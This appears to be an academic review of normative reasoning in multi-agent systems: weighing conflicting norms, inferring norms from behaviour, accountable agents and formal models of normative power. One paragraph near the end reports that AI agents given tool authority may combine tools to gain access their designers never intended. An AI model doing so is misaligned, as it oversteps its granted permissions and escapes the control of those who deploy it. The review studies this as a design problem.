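Oren had already proposed a method that relies less on numbers. In *Argumentation for Normative Reasoning*, from the AISB 2008 convention proceedings, Oren, Luck and Norman have the agent weigh reasons for and against an action, as a person might in an internal debate. They borrow the idea from the philosopher John Pollock.

The agent reasons with argument schemes, which are rules of inference that allow exceptions. One scheme lets it conclude from "I am obliged to do G" that it will do G. A permission not to do G undercuts that step, so the agent can't use the scheme. A statement that one obligation has priority over another undercuts the lesser one. If another argument defeats the more important obligation, the lesser one applies again.

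The agent then looks for a set of arguments that it can accept together. No argument in the set may attack another, and each must rest on a chain of support that starts from evidence. The set must also defend its members against supported attacks. A set that meets these conditions and cannot be enlarged without breaking them is called a preferred extension. If the agent finds more than one, its norms may conflict.

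Their example is a janitor who must clean a dirty floor. The mop is in a cupboard marked for authorised staff, and opening the cupboard sets off an alarm. The janitor has permission to open it, which lifts that restriction. He also has a duty not to set off the alarm, but cleaning has priority over it, so only one preferred extension remains, in which he opens the cupboard, sets off the alarm and cleans the floor. Without the statement about priority, there would be two preferred extensions, and he would have to choose which duty to ignore.

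The agent can give its reasons, which is an advantage over a utility calculation. An employer who disagrees can dispute the claim that cleaning matters more than the alarm, which is easier than disputing a score of 9. But somebody still has to supply the priorities. Where they are missing, Oren, Luck and Norman suggest that the agent assign gains and losses and use them to choose which norms to ignore, which brings back the problem of who sets the numbers. Their version also cannot represent when a norm begins or ends, and they call their method of computing the answer "brute force". They illustrate the approach with the janitor example but report no trial.

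*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) resolves conflicts between norms more mechanically, according to which norm is broader and which came later. A later obligation creates an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition, while a later prohibition cancels any earlier obligation that falls wholly within it. A narrower prohibition creates an exception to a broader obligation, whichever came first. These rules require no utilities or priorities, but some outcomes depend on which norm came first.

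### Inferring norms from behaviour

All these methods assume that the agent knows the norms. An agent that joins an existing society may not, because the rules may be unwritten or expressed in terms it doesn't share. Earlier researchers had newcomers infer norms from the sanctions they saw, but this teaches a newcomer little where most agents obey. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2013), Oren and Meneguzzi infer norms from obedient behaviour instead.

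The newcomer needs to know the plans available to everyone, such as the routes through a transport network. It infers an agent's goal from the agent's actions, much as a parser works out the structure of a sentence from its words. It then generates the other plans that would have achieved the same goal. Anything that agents always do may be an obligation, and anything that they could have done but always avoid may be a prohibition.

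Their example is travel from Aberdeen to Paris in a society that forbids passing through London. Suppose there are three routes, through London, Amsterdam and Dublin. The newcomer first sees a traveller go through Amsterdam. That route may be required, or London and Dublin may be forbidden. The next traveller goes through Dublin, which rules out a duty to use Amsterdam and a ban on Dublin. A ban on London remains possible, and each further journey that avoids London is consistent with it.

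If one traveller breaks the rule and goes through London, the basic method treats London as allowed, because it assumes that nobody ever violates a norm. It then permanently removes the ban from its candidate norms, even if every later traveller avoids London.

To cope with violations, Oren and Meneguzzi count the evidence for and against each possible norm. If 38 travellers avoid London and two pass through it, the ratio for the ban is 19 to 1. The newcomer accepts the ban if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

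The printed algorithm defeats its purpose because it never increases the count of evidence against an obligation, so anything an agent has done even once qualifies as a duty. After the first trip through London, the newcomer would conclude both that travellers must pass through London and that they must not. A final check deletes contradictory pairs, so a single violation would again remove the ban. The algorithm would work as intended if it counted every journey that avoids London as evidence against a duty to go there.

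Travellers may also avoid London because it costs more, and the method would mistake this for a ban. Similarly, if everyone has to pass through a town's only airport, the method will infer an obligation to do so. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge both problems. They mention an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, in which a newcomer identified the norms when every driver obeyed them, but inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys. That trial used a simpler version of the method, and they had not yet evaluated the full one.

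### Weighing the evidence with probabilities

Three years after that workshop, both authors joined Cranefield and Savarimuthu in replacing the counts with probabilities. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. After each observation, the newcomer updates the odds:

```
new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms)
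```

The method uses two kinds of evidence, the plans that agents choose and any visible sanctions. In their tests, the newcomer usually assumes that agents set out to comply 99% of the time, that others notice 99% of violations, and that they punish 99% of those they notice. It also allows a 1% chance at each step that somebody punishes an agent for no normative reason. With these figures and three equally likely routes to Paris, the odds of a ban on London change as follows:

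| Observed journey | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Avoids London | about 1.5 |
| Passes through London and is punished there | about 0.98 |
| Passes through London unpunished | about 0.0002 |

A punished violation barely changes the odds that a norm exists, because the violation is evidence against the norm and the punishment is almost equally strong evidence for it. An unpunished violation lowers the odds sharply, because the newcomer expects nearly every violation to be punished. In a society that seldom punishes, a newcomer with these settings would wrongly discard real norms.

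Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 nodes, with norms about which nodes an agent must or must not visit. They then scored the newcomer's behaviour on precision and recall. Precision is the percentage of its chosen plans that obey the true norms. Recall is the percentage of permissible plans that it still considers open to it, so an overcautious agent has low recall. The table gives both measures after 20 observations, averaged over 50 repetitions. "Sanction mining" is the earlier approach by Savarimuthu and others.

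| Chance of violation | Bayesian | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian method performed far better than the older methods, which inferred so many false norms that they ruled out nearly every permissible plan. But between 33% and 43% of the plans its agent chose still broke a norm.

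The comparison is probably unfair to plan recognition, whose score had fallen to zero by the fifth observation even where violations were rare. Cranefield and his co-authors gave it a threshold of 0.5, which accepts a ban even if agents do the banned thing almost twice as often as they avoid it. If they also programmed the algorithm as printed, the missing count would have added false obligations. They acknowledge that the test norms were in the Bayesian method's format, but argue that the comparison is still valid because it scores behaviour instead of the inferred norms.

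The method considers candidate norms one at a time, and it needs to know the other agents' goals and possible plans. Those conditions are easier to meet in a small network than in a city or a market. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies in this field in *Norm mining, identification, and detection* and found that gaps remain in how well the methods scale, adapt and apply to the real world.

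### When obeying the norm is not enough

The University of Aberdeen lists recent papers by Oren on responsibility, reputation and using language models to recognise goals. He returns to norms in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, where he and Cranefield (2026) argue that norms are necessary but not sufficient for accountability. An accountable agent must also be able to explain what it did, answer questions about it and accept a remedy. They propose a research agenda and have not built such an agent.

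Cranefield and Oren also question whether agents should be judged against the best possible result, which the 2011 agent seeks. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25, the passenger has no reason to complain that 20 was possible. They therefore suggest judging performance against an acceptable minimum, as service contracts usually do. An agent would still have to decide how to combine minimum standards that conflict, such as those for speed and safety.

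To give an account, the agent also needs to record the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered and its reasons for choosing one. For a norm-aware agent, this would presumably include the norms it decided to break and the values it gave them, so that others could challenge those values. Cranefield and Oren leave open how much an agent should record and how it should summarise this for a person. They suggest that language models could help with the questioning and the choice of remedy, but say that researchers still need to test this and reduce the models' tendency to make things up.

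In their main example, set in an earthquake, a delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes a longer route and meets an unmapped obstacle. Its supplies arrive hours late, and the wounded get worse. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial map. It replies that a norm allows such requests only for high-priority missions whose map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The robot had obeyed the norm, so a monitor would have found no violation. The operator concludes that the norm was at fault and lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots.

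## Who may change the rules

The operator in the earthquake example changed a norm for every robot. The delivery robot ran into the problem first but had no authority to change the limit itself. *A Model of Normative Power* (2010), by Oren, Luck and Miles, deals with this kind of difference in authority. Its opening example is a professor who can oblige a student to write a paper, but not to wash the professor's car. The student is capable of both, and the professor could demand either in much the same words.

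In their account, the professor has a normative power, a recognised ability to create, delete or modify norms. This power covers duties to write papers but not duties to wash cars.

### Power, ability and permission

The idea builds on a 1996 analysis of institutional power by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt use that analysis to separate what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do and what it may do. For example, anyone in a meeting can bang the table with a mallet, but this closes the meeting only when the chair does it.

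An organisation can also forbid an agent to use a power that the agent holds. Suppose a department bans professors from setting new work during exams. A professor who sets a paper anyway breaks the ban and needs to be held to account, but the student still has to write the paper. If the professor orders the student to wash a car, everyone can ignore the order because the professor has no power to give it.

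Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich (2023), in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, observe that computational systems generally don't distinguish between lacking permission to do something and lacking the power to do it. Such a system cannot record a rule change that was valid but forbidden. eFLINT, a language for writing norms, is an exception. According to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), its designers set out to support power as well as permission, prohibition and obligation.

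### Norm templates

Oren, Luck and Miles write a normative power as a tuple with four parts:

```
⟨ who holds it, when it applies, norms it removes, norms it inserts ⟩
```

The first part can name a role, so "professor(x)" gives the power to every professor. The last two parts are harder to fill in, because a tuple that listed every norm a professor might create would need an entry for each student, topic and deadline, including those nobody has thought of yet.

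The tuple therefore contains norm templates. A template is a general pattern that marks out a family of norms, and the professor may insert any norm that is a special case of it. To decide whether a norm is a special case, one compares it with the template part by part:

- The two must have the same type.
- The norm's activation condition must logically imply the template's. "If the student is enrolled and has finished the experiments" is a special case of "if the student is enrolled".
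- The norm's expiration condition must likewise imply the template's.
- The norm's targets must be among those that the template covers.
- The norm's normative condition must match the template's once the details that the template leaves open, such as which paper, have been filled in.

The last test cannot rely on logical implication. In the paper's example, "write a paper and steal" implies "write a paper", so if the test relied on implication, a professor with the power to demand papers could also demand theft by attaching it to a paper.

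The same trick still works on the expiration condition. Suppose the template allows duties that last until the end of term, and the professor imposes one that lasts "until the end of term and until I am satisfied". The longer condition implies the shorter one, so the new duty counts as a special case. But it can outlast the term, and if the professor is never satisfied, it lasts for ever. An extra requirement in the activation condition limits the power-holder because the duty arises less often, whereas one in the expiration condition makes the duty end less often. The template therefore puts no limit on how long a norm can bind.

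Reversing the test for the expiration condition alone would fix this. The template's condition would then have to imply the norm's, so every duty would have to end by the end of term. The professor could still impose a duty that lasts "until the end of term or until a journal accepts the paper", since it could not run past the end of term.

One of the paper's examples of a more general norm also conflicts with its stated definition, as does the direction in which the paper compares targets. The reversed comparison could do real damage in a working system, because a power over one class of students would cover a duty imposed on the whole university but not a duty imposed on a single member of the class.

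### Moving a deadline

The two lists of norms are enough to express the usual kinds of rule change. Take a conference with a deadline of 21 August, which the organisers want to move to 28 August:

| Change | Norms removed | Norms inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | None | Duty to submit by 21 August |
| Deletion | Duty to submit by 21 August | None |
| Modification | Duty to submit by 21 August | Duty to submit by 28 August |
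| Derogation | None | Permission to submit as late as 28 August |

Derogation leaves a norm in place and makes an exception to it, which is how permissions work in Oren's later papers. Modification and derogation both give authors another week, but modification removes the old deadline, while derogation keeps it and lets it apply again when the permission ends. An author who submits on 30 August is then two days late by the modified deadline and nine days late by the original one, which matters if the penalty depends on which deadline the author missed. Derogation is also easier to undo, because the organisers only have to withdraw the permission.

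Oren, Luck and Miles admit that deletion is imprecise, since it removes every norm that matches the template. An organiser creates a norm by picking one of the possible matches, but deleting with the same template to excuse one sick author could excuse everybody. Whoever drafts the powers would need narrower templates for deletion than for creation.

They also acknowledge that simultaneous changes can clash, for example if one organiser extends the deadline at the moment another abolishes it. In their 2016 conference paper *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker propose that the most recent change takes precedence and that contradictory changes made at the same moment cancel each other out. This gives a definite answer, but it also lets any organiser block a colleague's change by issuing the opposite one at the same time.

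Under the 2010 model, the resulting rules can still conflict. Two professors can each use a valid power and leave a student with duties that cannot both be met. The student then has to choose between the duties, using utilities, priorities or some other method.

### Powers over powers

Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* that an agent gets a power through the use of another power. This seems to require an endless chain of powers, each granted through the use of another.

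Oren, Luck and Miles extend their model with general powers, which can add or remove other powers as well as norms. A general power's tuple may describe further powers, but the descriptions have to end in ordinary normative powers, which act only on norms, so each tuple is finite. This doesn't explain who held the first power, and any working system has to start with some powers already in place. Marino and colleagues explicitly list the initial powers as facts that no earlier event brought about.

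General powers make delegation possible. A professor who holds one can give a teaching assistant the power to set papers. Both can then set papers, unless the same act removes the professor's own power to do so, which transfers it to the assistant. If someone has recorded each step, a student who objects to a paper can find out which power the assistant used, who granted it and under what general power.

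Taking away a power does not always cancel the norms its holder has already made. In the 2010 model, a power removes only what its tuple lists, so the assistant's papers would remain due unless the professor's power also covered them. King and colleagues allow rule changes to apply retroactively. In one of their cases, a parliament requires people to paint new fences white, and somebody builds a fence. The monarch then cancels the rule from the day it began. The parliament responds by abolishing the monarch's power to cancel rules, effective from before the monarch used it. The cancellation therefore never took effect, and the builder has to paint the fence white.

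King and colleagues also limit changes according to their effects, which a template cannot do. One of their cases comes from a 2008 British law that retroactively taxed UK residents in foreign business partnerships. Under their rule, a change is legal only if it doesn't put anyone in breach in the past who was innocent under the earlier rules. To apply the rule, the system compares the past under the old rules with the past under the proposed ones. A template checks only the terms of the new norm, so it would allow a retroactive tax if those terms fitted. King and colleagues worked through five cases on paper and left an implementation for later.

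### Power on paper and control in practice

*The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, by Jones, Artikis and Pitt, criticises the 2010 model, although work by one of the three helped inspire it. They object that the model goes straight from an informal idea of power to a tuple in first-order logic, presumably to make computation easier. The tuple records that a professor is "able to exercise" a power, but the model does not define that phrase, so readers have to rely on its ordinary English meaning. Jones and colleagues accept simplification in principle, but argue that without a fuller analysis nobody can tell what has been left out.

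The tuple omits the act by which an agent uses a power, such as sending a form or holding a vote. King and colleagues include it, since each of their rules specifies which event counts as which change. A monitor also needs this act, because to report that a student has failed to write a paper, it must first establish that the professor imposed the duty, which requires an event that some observer can report.

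The other omission is practical ability, which Marino and colleagues model separately. In their example, an owner gives goods to a broker to sell. The broker's power to sell ends if the owner terminates the arrangement or the broker goes bankrupt, and after a bankruptcy a creditor may seize the goods. They check every situation the parties could reach against two tests. Each power or duty must be one that its holder could still act on, and each action that an agent can take at that moment must fall under a power it holds. The example fails in three ways:

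- The broker sells the goods and still has the power to sell them.
- The broker goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell, but can still hand the goods to a buyer.
- The creditor seizes the goods, and the broker still has a duty to sell them.

The first and third need only a better rule about when the power or duty ends. Changing the rules cannot fix the second. Marino and colleagues prove that in their model no change to the norms affects what the agents can physically do, so the designer has to change the system, for instance by making a sale impossible after a bankruptcy. This is regimentation, and it is needed only here, where withdrawing a power isn't enough.

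They see the same risk in current AI agents, and cite the July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform. An agent with authority to use certain tools for a task may combine their effects to gain access that its designers never intended. But in their own model, an act by an agent without the necessary power still changes the norms exactly as a valid act would. The analysis flags the act as illegitimate but does not make it void, so it would not protect the student from the order to wash the car. Sixteen years after the 2010 paper, they also find that the normative frameworks still under active development concentrate on obligations and permissions and leave power "underserved".

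### Which rules a power-holder would choose

A power determines which norms its holder can impose. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos (2013) consider which norms the holder will want to impose. They give every obligation a creditor, the agent that wants it fulfilled. The target may not care about the obligation and may comply only to avoid a sanction, so the obligation expresses the creditor's preference about how events should turn out.

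They then look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent could get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own strategy. A power-holder should add an obligation if it likes every equilibrium of the new system at least as much as every equilibrium of the old one. Where it is indifferent between two outcomes, the new system must have at least one equilibrium but fewer than the old system, so that the agents' behaviour is easier to predict.

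Their example is a student who wants to keep a library book until week three, although the library requires it back by week two, but who wants most of all to avoid a fine. The library cannot impose fines itself, but a finance agent can. At first there are two equilibria, apparently because the finance agent has no stake in the matter. The student returns the book on time in the equilibrium where the agent would fine a late borrower, and keeps it in the one where the agent wouldn't.

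The library then considers adding an obligation to pay a fine for a late book. With this obligation in place, only one equilibrium remains, in which the student returns the book on time and nobody pays anything.

The text describes this as an obligation on the finance agent to impose the fine, but the formula makes the student the target and the finance agent the creditor. Only the formula works, because a creditor prefers that others fulfil the obligations owed to it, which gives the finance agent a reason to collect. If the finance agent were only the target, it would have no more reason to comply than the student had, and the library would need a further sanction to make it act.

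The result relies on strong assumptions: every agent is selfish and rational, and the equilibria depend on a full list of everyone's preferences. Oren and his co-authors planned to add agents that fulfil obligations out of friendship, and to refine their notion of normative power.

Even so, the example raises a problem for anyone who wants to hold rule-makers to account. Whether the power-holder should add an obligation depends only on its own preferences, and the student's preferences matter only as a means of changing the student's behaviour. Since nobody pays the fine in the final equilibrium, a ruinous fine would suit the library as well as a small one. Any limit on the fine has to be part of the power itself, for example a template that fixes the amount.

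The creditor's name would not show whom the rule was meant to serve either, because the library adds the obligation for its own benefit but the creditor is the finance agent. The five-part norm of 2008 has no field for a creditor or for the norm's creator. A student who wanted to challenge the fine would need a separate record of who imposed it, when, and under which power.
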